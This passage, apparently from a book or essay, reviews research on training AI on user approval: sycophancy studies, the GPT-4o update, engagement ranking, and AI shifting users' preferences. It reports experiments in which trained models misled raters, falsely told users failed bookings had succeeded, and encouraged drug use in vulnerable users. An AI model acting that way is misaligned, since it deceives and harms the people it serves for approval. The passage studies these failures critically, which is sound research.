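When the AI was trained on immediate feedback, customers' ratings kept rising while their real gain fell below zero, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. Ratings and gains rose together when the feedback was delayed.

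Liang and colleagues then tested the trained assistants on 200 people, half of whom used each version:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on delayed feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real gain (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected ratings only at the end of each conversation would have seen almost no difference between the two assistants.

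A customer who rates a chatbot's advice before seeing the outcome has to rely on a forecast, and most of the information behind that forecast comes from the chatbot. Training can therefore raise the rating either by improving the advice or by making the forecast more optimistic. Catalogue shoppers who ordered winter coats on freezing days also had to rely on a forecast.

The experiment made deception unusually easy, because customers could not check claims before buying and the people in the final test were not spending their own money. The experiment shows that training on immediate approval can make an assistant act against its users' interests, but not how often this happens with commercial chatbots. Delayed feedback also requires an observable outcome. The researchers simulated the outcomes, which is easy for a missing feature on a television, but they accept that longer chains of cause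 and effect would need something more elaborate.

### Misleading the people who give the feedback

Paid raters usually have only a few minutes for each answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people limited time to judge answers to difficult reading questions and programming problems. Training on approval made the models' answers more convincing but no more accurate. People accepted wrong answers more often after this training, by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

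A chatbot generally has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, but it often has a good deal about a user, who may have described a marriage, an illness or a drinking problem a few messages earlier. Some developers would like to train directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which cost nothing to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what this training could lead to in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

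The experiment began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small commercial-style model that already had safety training and at first behaved properly in almost every conversation. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. After a few rounds of training on these ratings, the model told users that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had returned an error. It also agreed with political opinions however extreme they were, and encouraged users who said they wanted to take drugs or steal.

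In those conversations every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, so the researchers reduced the share to 2 per cent in conversations about personal problems. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to the users who rewarded it and sensible advice to the rest. To see why, suppose 100 users ask for help in resisting a drug, and 98 of them reward sensible advice while two reward encouragement to take it. A model that gives everyone sensible advice earns 98 thumbs up, one that encourages everyone earns two, and one that can tell the users apart and gives each the response they reward earns 100.

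At first, the notes about the vulnerable users described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which gave the model an obvious clue. But the researchers got similar results without telling the model that these users were gullible.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language didn't detect the problem. After training in which 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the model scored the same as it had before. Adding safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful advice. The team also used another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

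No real users took part, and Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected trouble. Their conclusion depends on at least a few real users rewarding advice that harms them. That assumption seems modest, since many people want to be reassured about harmful choices, such as having another drink.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users quickly complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. The company began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

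In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and it acknowledged that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. Before the launch, automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage, and it launched the update because of the good test results and the positive user response.

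Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* for training AI on long-term well-being, take the withdrawal as a sign that excessive flattery is more than a rare accident. The flattery does resemble what Williams and colleagues had found in simulation a few months earlier. But OpenAI had changed several things at once and did not publish a test with only the user ratings removed. Its account is therefore an informed diagnosis, and nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

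The complaints are also evidence about what approval ratings measure. People who liked individual answers turned against the model once they saw that it praised everyone. A thumbs up records a user's opinion of one answer, and a user can like every compliment without wanting an adviser who compliments them all day.

### What engagement-based ranking selects

Social media companies have trained systems on users' reactions for much longer. Paying people to leave Facebook made them slightly happier, but this is little evidence about the effect of its ranking algorithm. Smitha Milli and colleagues tested a ranking algorithm directly in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025).

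In February 2023, researchers collected posts that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for 806 users, along with the most recent posts from accounts those users followed. The algorithm favoured posts it predicted people would react to, for instance by liking or replying. The users then said how each post made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62 per cent expressed anger and 46 per cent expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52 and 38 per cent of the recent ones. Users reported that the algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about their opponents, and they did not prefer those posts to the recent ones.

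For posts in general, though, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices. Reactions were a fair guide to what people wanted from most of their feed, but a poor one for posts where anger makes people reply. Re-ranking the posts by what users said they wanted reduced anger and hostility, but it also showed users fewer posts from the other side, which may have worsened another fault in the feed. The audit covered one platform during one period, and it measured what users thought of the posts, not how their lives went afterwards.

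### Advice about a quarrel

Someone who has fallen out with a friend may ask a chatbot who was right. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the chatbot takes the user's side.

To measure how often AI does this, the researchers first gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and other members vote on who was at fault. The vote had gone against the writer in every post, but the models endorsed the writer's behaviour 51 per cent of the time. The researchers also tested the models on 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document. Among answers that took a clear position, 47 per cent endorsed the act.

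They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined that they were the person at fault in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a conflict in their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. The table shows how much the sycophantic replies changed people's answers on scales from 1 to 7, compared with the critical ones.

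| | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Own dispute (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far they felt in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

In messages to the other person, three-quarters of the participants who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had read endorsement. Yet people rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and were about 13 per cent more willing to consult the same adviser again. Training a chatbot on these ratings would make it worse at helping people reconcile.

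People rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but the advice changed their view of the dispute just as much. A warm, human-sounding style made no difference to how much their view changed either.

The size of the harm is less certain, because the experiments had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left it out because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Without it, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. The experiments also measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised. In the real conflicts, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to stand firm.

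The friend on the other side of the quarrel doesn't rate the chatbot's advice. Even if the user never regretted that advice, a record of the user's satisfaction would leave out the friend, who is still waiting for an apology.

### Ordinary decisions, with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared a sycophantic chatbot with no chatbot and got a more reassuring result. They gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30. The tasks included dividing $3 with a stranger, investing money for a year and estimating a tax bill, and in most of them the participants' choices could affect what they earned. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes.

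The chatbot was sycophantic. Of the considerations it raised, 62 per cent supported the user's leaning, and it raised any given argument much more often with users who already favoured the side it supported. If users had taken these arguments at face value, those who leaned in opposite directions should have moved further apart. Of the 249 researchers whom the two economists surveyed, 82 per cent predicted that the gap would widen.

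Instead, the gap shrank by about a fifth, from 1.03 standard deviations to 0.81. People who used the chatbot were also 0.12 standard deviations more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery, allow for it, and still learn from the arguments on the other side. They also found that people who used AI at least once a week moved further from their first leaning than people who used it less, which fits this explanation.

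Users could discount flattery only up to a point. A version instructed to make people feel confident in their leaning raised considerations supporting it 77 per cent of the time. With that version, the gap was about the same as with no chatbot, so the extra flattery had cancelled most of the benefit of the advice.

Users rated the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, though that last difference is only weakly significant. Cheng's participants preferred flattery, but the results are compatible because Cheng compared flattery with criticism, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot, which already flatters, with one that flatters more. People may like a moderate amount best. If so, training on approval would lead to that amount rather than to pure flattery, which is better but still not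 what an honest adviser would do.

The decisions also differ in how much they involve a person's pride. Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear difference between moral tasks and others, but their moral tasks were things like giving money to a stranger. Changing your mind about such a gift is easier than accepting that you treated a friend badly.

### Whether current models flatter less

Developers have known about sycophancy for years, and much of the public has known about it since OpenAI withdrew its update. Still, the measurements don't show that it has declined.

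Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chatbots in September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones. Since 2024, the average share of supporting arguments has fallen by 0.24 percentage points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

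*The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports average sycophancy scores of 1.43, 1.83 and 1.48 for three generations of Google's Gemini, where higher is worse. The rise in the middle generation, Gemini 2.5, is statistically reliable but small, and Gemini 3.0's score is not measurably different from Gemini 2.0's.

According to Vladimir Gubailovsky's report in the Russian magazine *TechInsider*, Stanford researchers who tracked known weaknesses of language models over time found that the tendency to agree with the user had grown. It was one of three weaknesses that grew, while almost half disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them. The newest models hardly ever invent references.

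These studies used different tests, and a model can improve on one kind of sycophancy while getting worse on another. Overall, sycophancy seems to have stayed roughly level since 2024, while models improved greatly at almost everything else. We would expect this if users mildly reward sycophancy and developers correct only the excesses.

### How much of the sycophancy comes from ratings

Most researchers have blamed preference training, the stage at which developers train a model on people's comparisons. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* by testing models at every stage of development. Few developers publish intermediate versions, so the team used three small open models: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3.

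A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Developers then train it to imitate example conversations, and after that they train it on preferences. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 also had a last stage that rewarded them on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. The table gives the average sycophancy of the three models after each stage, in per cent.

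| Test | Text prediction | Example conversations | Preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 68 | 55 | 52 | 52 |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 72 | 85 | 89 | 93 |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 47 | 78 | 79 | 78 |

When models gave advice, nearly all of the increase in sycophancy came from training on example conversations. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons (three models on three tests), by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest late increase came in the last stage of training, after preference training had ended, when OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points.

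This is good evidence that comparisons between answers are not the only source of sycophancy, and that removing them wouldn't be enough to eliminate it. It is weaker evidence that training on approval doesn't contribute to sycophancy. Other AI models that had been through preference training wrote many of the example conversations. Yang and colleagues could not trace that influence, so the examples may have passed on sycophancy those models had learned from approval. They also found that, in the preference data for all three models, the answers people or AI judges had preferred showed more signs of sycophancy than the rejected ones. The three models are also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so larger commercial systems may differ.

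Yang's results don't contradict the training experiments. Liang and Williams showed what training on approval can do to a model when the people giving the approval are easy to mislead. Yang measured its effects in three models whose developers were trying to make good general assistants.

Some harms may have nothing to do with how developers train a model. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, criticise training on short-term preferences but say it is not the only cause of the problems they describe. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who at first became more productive with AI but gradually lost some of their expertise. If they lost it through lack of practice, a more accurate and less flattering AI would have had the same effect, or a larger one, because they would have relied on it more.

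### Where approval is a good guide

Training on approval is also a large part of why chatbots are useful. In 2022, OpenAI reported that raters preferred answers from InstructGPT, a model trained this way, to answers from GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. Raters' approval doesn't prove that the answers were better, but on a separate test InstructGPT also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

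Anderson and colleagues accept that training on approval works well when people can judge success on the spot, as with a clear explanation or a program that runs. They are concerned about relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals, where the answer a person wants to hear often differs from the one that would help. They cite research in which people readily followed an AI's personal advice but were no better off for it. Similarly, buyers can judge bread on the spot more easily than a gym membership.

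Companionship is harder to classify. A lonely person who enjoys talking to a chatbot has already benefited, whatever happens later. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. Denton and colleagues report that practising a difficult conversation with an AI can make people more confident about having it with a human. They also describe evidence that companions can reduce lasting loneliness among people who already have some social life, and other evidence of dependence and withdrawal. An average over all users could hide both the benefits and the harms.

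Users' reactions don't settle the matter either. Anderson and colleagues note that people complained when ChatGPT was too flattering and also when it became cold. After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users said they missed the old model, and the company soon restored it for paying subscribers. Some had probably lost a real comfort, but others may have become dependent on something that was doing them little good, and both groups would have made the same complaint.

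Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues tried to separate the two possibilities in *Neural Steering Vectors Reveal Dose and Exposure-Dependent Impacts of Human-AI Relationships* (2025). Psychologists who study addiction distinguish wanting from liking, because a smoker can crave cigarettes as strongly as ever while enjoying them less. In randomised trials with 3,532 people, the researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to increase or reduce its tendency to seek a relationship with the user. Some participants talked to it repeatedly over a month.

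People enjoyed the relationship-seeking AI less with repeated use, but still showed signs of wanting it. Moderate relationship-seeking appealed to them most and produced the most attachment, much as Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were content with moderate flattery. After a month, the researchers found no discernible benefit to participants' psychological and social health.

A company that judged its chatbot by how many people came back would have counted the participants' continued desire to use it as a success. But the participants had signed up for a study, and most had not sought out an AI companion. Someone who starts using one after a bereavement may benefit more than the participants did, or find it harder to stop.

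## Harmful wants, and wants that AI changes

Hawtrey's second objection, that some satisfactions are bad, becomes more serious as AI systems get better at learning what people want. Even a system that never flattered anyone, allowed for every common mistake, and knew exactly what each user wanted would give expert help to a manager who wanted to humiliate a trainee.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice and the basis of preference-based alignment, does not specify which preferences are acceptable. It requires only that a person's preferences be consistent with one another, and a sadist's preferences may meet that requirement.

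### Spite, pride and envy

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) proposes that a machine's only purpose should be to realise human preferences, which it would learn mainly from behaviour. He imagines a household robot loyal to its owner, Harriet. If Harriet enjoys other people's suffering, the robot will look for legal or undetectable ways to hurt them and report back so that she can enjoy the results. Russell doubts that laws could contain such a robot, because it would keep finding loopholes.

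A robot that served everybody equally would still have a problem. Russell describes a person's utility as their own well-being plus some multiple of other people's:

Alice's utility = Alice's well-being + c × Bob's well-being

The number c is positive if Alice is kind to Bob, zero if she is indifferent, and negative if his suffering pleases her. A machine that adds up everyone's utility counts Bob's well-being once in his own utility and again, multiplied by c, in Alice's. If c is −0.5, Bob's well-being gets a total weight of 0.5. If Alice and two other people each have a c of −0.5 toward Bob, his weight is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the machine raises the total by making him miserable.

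Russell responds with Harsanyi's rule, which gives no weight to malicious preferences. Setting each negative c to zero restores Bob's weight to 1. Russell generally thinks AI researchers have no right to decide what people should prefer, but he finds it reasonable here for them to put a cautious "thumb on the scales of justice".

The rule leaves kind preferences in the sum, so the machine oddly favours selfish people over kind ones. If Bob gives Alice's well-being half the weight of his own, and she is indifferent to his, the sum gives her well-being a weight of 1.5 and his a weight of 1. Russell replies that Bob would be at peace with this, as a parent is with a newborn. This reply is convincing for a parent, but less so for a generous employee with a selfish colleague.

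Pride and envy are harder to exclude. Alice may be unhappy that Bob has more than she does, or pleased that he has less. If e measures her envy and p her pride, Russell's formula becomes

Alice's utility = (1 + e + p) × Alice's well-being + (c − e − p) × Bob's well-being

Envy and pride both reduce the weight Alice puts on Bob's welfare, as malice would. Russell therefore treats envy and pride alike, while Harsanyi excluded envy but not pride.

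But Russell hesitates to exclude envy and pride, because they are very common, may be essential to self-esteem, and are hard to separate from a lack of concern for others. The formula illustrates the last problem. Suppose one Alice has a concern for Bob of c = 0.5 and a total of 0.2 for envy and pride, so she weights her own well-being at 1.2 and Bob's at 0.3. A second Alice has c = 0.25 and no envy or pride, so her weights are 1 and 0.25. Each will give up a unit of her own well-being only if Bob gains more than four, so in this model they make identical choices. A machine that removed envy and pride would have to credit the first Alice with twice as much concern for Bob as the second, but it could not learn this from her choices.

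Many innocent requests also involve competitive wants. Two applicants for the same job may each ask a chatbot to improve their application, and both may rate its help highly. Refusing to help either of them would be absurd, but unless the better applications help the employer choose, the applicants' gains cancel out despite the high ratings.

A machine could learn that people are spiteful without becoming spiteful, and Russell stresses that his machines would not imitate the people they observe. This is less reassuring when developers train a chatbot to produce whatever people pick. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* lists human preferences among the possible sources of spite in AI. It suggests filtering out feedback that might select for spite, and not selecting AI agents for how well they do relative to others. A less spiteful AI might be easier to exploit,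 but the organisation doesn't think this outweighs the benefit.

### Separate scores for help and harm

Chatbot developers faced the problem early, because some users ask for help with fraud or violence. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected two kinds of comparison. In one, workers asked a model for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful answer. In the other, workers tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and picked the more harmful answer, which the training then discouraged.

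A reward model trained only on comparisons of helpfulness, or only on comparisons of harm, did much worse than chance at predicting the other kind. A system trained on helpfulness alone would therefore have tended to favour the harmful answers. The workers' choices could correct this only because the developers had also asked them about harm. Bai's team let the workers decide what counted as harmful.

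Somebody also has to decide how much harm outweighs how much help. One simple method is to subtract a multiple of the harm:

score = help − k × harm

Say a user asks how to open a locked shed. Full instructions score 3 for help and 1 for harm, and a refusal scores 0 for both. If k, the weight on harm, is 2, the instructions have a total score of 1 and the system gives them. If k is 4, the total is −1 and the system refuses. People who have locked themselves out will want a lower k than people who have been burgled. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Josef Dai and colleagues instead set a limit on expected harm and trained the system to be as helpful as possible within it. Their algorithm adjusts k automatically, but a person still has to choose the limit.

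Later in 2022, Bai and colleagues replaced human labels for harmlessness with labels from an AI model that applied a short list of written principles. They did this partly because human raters had rewarded evasive answers, so earlier models often refused to discuss difficult subjects. Developers now rely heavily on much longer written rules. Written rules make the judgement about harm easier to inspect, but someone is still adding that judgement to users' choices.

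### Prejudice in the choices

Prejudice can also affect the labels used to train filters against it. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Maarten Sap and colleagues asked Americans to rate how toxic social media posts were. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic, and more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. A filter trained on their ratings would let through some racist abuse and block some posts by the people it targets.

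Reward models show a related pattern. *Rejected Dialects* (Joel Mire and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 of them and found that they were about 4 per cent less accurate at predicting human preferences for text in African American English. They also often scored such text below matching text in the English of most white Americans. The lower scores may partly reflect a reasonable wish for standard English in a business letter, but they can't show how much, because a rater who wants a formal letter and a rater who looks down on the dialect will pick the same answer.

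Removing open prejudice from a language model may leave covert prejudice in place. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models text in African American English without mentioning race. The models matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs than they did speakers of standard English. Training on human feedback had made the models' explicit statements about Black people more favourable but had not removed the prejudice against the dialect.

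A developer who wants to discard prejudiced choices needs a definition of prejudice and can't get one from the choices alone. Suppose one patient asks a booking assistant for a woman doctor and another asks for a white doctor. Both are choosing by a characteristic unrelated to medical skill. Many people would grant the first request and refuse the second, and they could give good reasons, such as privacy during an examination. Those reasons concern what each request means and whom it harms, which the developer can't learn from a record of how often patients make each request.

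### When the system changes the taste

Filtering works on wants that people already have, but an AI system can also create wants and then satisfy them. Suppose a video service can offer a user one of two feeds. She rates a feed of cookery videos at 5 a day, and always will. She now rates a feed of celebrity quarrels at only 2 a day, but after watching it for ten days she will have acquired a taste for quarrels and will rate it at 8.

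*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models such cases formally. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system's actions change the world and a fixed reward function scores the results. In the paper's model, the reward function depends on the person's state of mind, including tastes, beliefs and moods, which the system's actions can also change. An action can therefore earn a reward and also change how the person will score later actions. The instruction to maximise total reward is then incomplete, because it doesn't specify which state of mind to use for scoring.

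Over a 30-day month, the two feeds compare as follows:

| Tastes that count | Quarrels | Cookery | Better feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her tastes at the start | 30 × 2 = 60 | 30 × 5 = 150 | Cookery |
| Her tastes on each day | (10 × 2) + (20 × 8) = 180 | 150 | Quarrels |
| Her tastes at the end | 30 × 8 = 240 | 150 | Quarrels |
| Old and new tastes equally | 30 × 5 = 150 | 150 | Neither |

All four rows are based on the same facts about the user. More data about her would make the ratings more precise, but it wouldn't determine which row to use.

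### Where each rule fails

Scoring a system each day by the tastes the user has that day rewards it for making her easier to please. The rule seems natural, since she is the one living through that day, and Carroll and colleagues think that systems that learn to recommend content from clicks work roughly this way. In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He rates the first at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. After three steps the total is +100, compared with 0 for leaving him alone, so the system converts him.

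Making the system plan less far ahead sometimes helps. The quarrels feed beats cookery only if the system plans more than 20 days ahead, twice the time it takes for the user's taste to change. But a system that plans only a short way ahead can favour clickbait, because it counts today's click and leaves out the later loss of the user's trust. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no length of planning removes every incentive for harmful influence.

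The rule that counts only final tastes appeals to people who trust hindsight. Delayed feedback worked well for the AI shop assistants that Liang and colleagues trained, because discovering that a television lacks 8K doesn't change whether the customer needs 8K. Hindsight is less trustworthy when the system has influenced the person who looks back. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat well. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits, and she ends up contentedly eating badly. Like the fox who decides that the grapes are sour, she now wants less, but in her case the assistant caused the change. Carroll and colleagues see a similar incentive to influence raters in standard RLHF.

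Judging a system by people's initial tastes looks safer, because the system gains nothing directly by changing their later tastes, which don't count, but the initial tastes may be bad. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when training begins, a system following this rule will try to keep him believing, even if he would otherwise have begun to doubt. Serving people's initial tastes can also make them lose those tastes. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as one would make him hate it. A system that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there after he wants to leave.

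One could instead choose the tastes that the person would endorse on reflection. This resembles Harsanyi's appeal to informed preferences and has the same difficulty, that someone must decide what good reflection involves. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes a more practical test, which limits how much the person regrets the outcome, at the end, compared with a readily available alternative. This test alone would allow the quarrels feed, because the user ends up liking it. The paper therefore adds other limits, for example on how far a system may shift a person's preferences and beliefs, and on how much conflict it may create between short-term wants and long-term values. These limits address the right problem, but each needs a threshold, which the ratings don't provide.

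The remaining rules avoid these choices by being cautious. A developer could judge results by the tastes people would have had without the system, or forbid the system to change how their tastes develop. Either rule would exclude much of what a good tutor does. Carroll and colleagues propose allowing an action plan only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing in every state of mind they might reach. Suppose the user would rate having no feed at 4, both before and after acquiring a taste for quarrels. Cookery passes because she would rate it 5 in both cases, and quarrels fail because she would rate them only 2 with her present tastes. In Bob's case, though, only doing nothing passes. Under the same rule, a therapy chatbot might have to stay silent whenever one possible version of the patient would object to getting better.

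Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules and found that each either invites harmful influence or is too cautious to be of much use. Their examples are small and artificial, so they can show that a rule can fail but not how often real systems change what people want.

### How much AI changes what people want

Russell thinks the effect is already large. He argues that algorithms trained to maximise clicks can get more of them by making users more predictable, and that people with extreme political views are more predictable. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. The direct evidence is much weaker than his claim. When Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 US election, they found no significant change in political polarisation. Three months may be too short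 to undo years of influence, but the result does not support the idea that ranking quickly changes people's politics.

Conversation may have more effect. In the month-long trials of relationship-seeking AI by Kirk and colleagues, people who talked to the warmer versions ended the month more interested in future AI companionship than people who talked to the colder ones, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. A single conversation had no such effect a month later. People also found the warmer versions more engaging, but the gap shrank from 11 points to 4. Developers who collected only first impressions would therefore have overestimated the warmer versions' lasting appeal and trained systems that increased the demand for them.

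The average effect on demand is modest, but it is experimental evidence that an AI system can increase the want it serves. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) argues that when a system helps to induce a want, satisfying that want is no longer independent evidence of welfare. If the user in the feed example acquired a taste for quarrels and would then pay £8 a month for them, an economist would record a benefit that did not exist when she signed up.

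Systems that learn each user's preferences separately could make this easier. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours such systems but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts a user's wants towards its own ends and then appears only to be serving them. Kirk and colleagues found that remembering past conversations had little effect on most of what they measured, but their AI was not promoting a product or party, so the finding is weak evidence about systems that do.

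### Teachers and friends do it too

A natural reply is that the people who matter to us change what we want. Friends get us to like music we used to dislike, and a good teacher gets pupils to care about things they had never heard of. Kanwal and Tran add that societies do this deliberately, through moral education and campaigns against smoking. They regard influence on preferences as unavoidable and not bad in itself.

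The reply is right that a change in taste is no objection by itself, but such a change makes the ratings less informative. Suppose a girl rates her piano lessons at 2 and, after a year of them, at 8. The quarrels feed received the same ratings, so a system that works only from ratings can't approve of the lessons and reject the feed. Carroll and colleagues likewise observe that the influence on Bob can seem desirable if the story changes and the numbers stay the same.

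Part of the difference may be that the girl has learned something. Russell distinguishes discovering a preference from changing one. Someone who tries durian, a strong-smelling fruit, and finds it delicious has learned something about her own tastes, whereas a drug that alters her tastes has changed them. The distinction helps in clear cases like these, but it is harder to say whether the user discovered that she had always been the kind of person who enjoys quarrels or became one in ten days.

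Russell would therefore ask people which processes of change they accept, not where those processes should lead. Someone might welcome travel, debate or time alone to think, expecting their preferences to improve without knowing how. By this test, a pupil who knows what the lessons are for and can stop them is in a better position than a user whose feed changes her tastes without her knowledge. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), the trait respondents most disliked in AI was taking a position and trying to influence users. About 18 per cent opposed it, often because they wanted to make their own decisions.

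Users' answers can depend on when developers ask. In Kirk's trials, people who had talked to the relationship-seeking AI placed it about 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend than people who had talked to the colder versions placed theirs. Someone who has come to see a chatbot as a friend may accept influence from it that she would have refused on the first day.

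## Other aims for alignment than satisfying preferences

People sometimes approve of AI answers that harm them, ask for help in hurting others, or pick up new wants from the system. Developers therefore have reason to train AI for something other than approval. Researchers have proposed several other aims, which are easier to compare by applying them to a single case.

Martin has £60,000 in savings and wants to leave his job to open a board-game café. Rent, wages and supplies would cost £9,000 a month. He expects 70 customers a day to spend £6 each, which would bring in £10,500 in a month of 25 working days. Similar cafés nearby get about 40 customers a day, which at £6 each would bring in £6,000 a month. At that rate he would lose £3,000 a month, and his savings would run out in 20 months. He is about to sign the lease, and he asks a chatbot to tell him that the plan is great.

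### Gabriel's six aims

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things that an AI system could follow. The right-hand column applies them to Martin.

| Aim | What the system does | What Martin probably gets |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What he tells it to do | Praise |
| Expressed intentions | What he means by what he says | Praise, or help in making the café succeed, depending on what he means |
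| Revealed preferences | What his behaviour suggests he prefers | Praise, if he has liked encouraging answers before |
| Informed preferences | What he would want if he were rational and informed | The figures from similar cafés |
| Interests or well-being | What is objectively best for him | A warning, and perhaps an attempt to talk him out of it |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as he or his society defines this | An honest answer that also considers anyone who depends on his savings |

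A system that takes instructions literally can give people what they ask for instead of what they want, as King Midas found when everything he touched turned to gold. Gabriel gives the example of an AI agent that learned to get a high score in a boat-racing game by going round in circles without ever finishing the race. A system that understands intentions avoids this problem, but Martin can sincerely intend something that will ruin him. His past behaviour also helps little, because behaviour is a poor guide to situations that people rarely face, and he has never signed a commercial lease.

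A system that followed Martin's informed preferences would correct his forecast. But Gabriel points out, following Hume, that a person can be fully informed, reason well and still want to harm himself or others. A system that served Martin's interests would not help him harm himself. Serving a person's interests can still be wrong, since stealing may be in his interest.

Gabriel favours values, partly because a moral principle can combine the other aims. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for example, lets people act as they wish unless they would harm someone else. A chatbot that followed it would leave the decision to Martin, but might object if half of the £60,000 belonged to his wife. Reasonable people disagree about values, so Gabriel looks for fair ways to choose principles they could all accept. He doesn't think developers must first discover the true morality.

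### What alignment researchers use in practice

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a 2024 report by Gabriel and colleagues, describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for alignment, but technical research has mostly relied on preferences. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite four influential works on training AI assistants, and closely read the 94 in which values were a central topic. Of these 94, 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, and 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them. Only 9 per cent based values on principles. In 91 per cent, the researchers didn't identify whose values they meant.

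The sample probably exaggerates the reliance on preferences, because the four works that Smart and colleagues started from are about training AI on human preferences. The finding that 79 per cent of the papers left values undefined is also uncertain. Pairs of readers agreed about 75 per cent of the time on whether a paper defined values, and they would have agreed about 67 per cent of the time if each had said "no" to a random 79 per cent of the papers. They agreed about 86 per cent of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles. The finding that preferences dominated this research is therefore more reliable than the 79 per cent figure.

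### The preferences people would have

A developer who accepts that people make mistakes could train a system to satisfy their informed preferences. The system would start from Martin's actual choices and predict how they would change if he knew more. If he would drop the plan on learning that similar cafés get 40 customers a day, the system should tell him so.

This answers Hawtrey's objection about mistakes, but nobody can observe the informed Martin to check the prediction, and he may have no settled preference to predict. Given the same figures, he might keep his savings, or he might risk them because he would always regret not trying.

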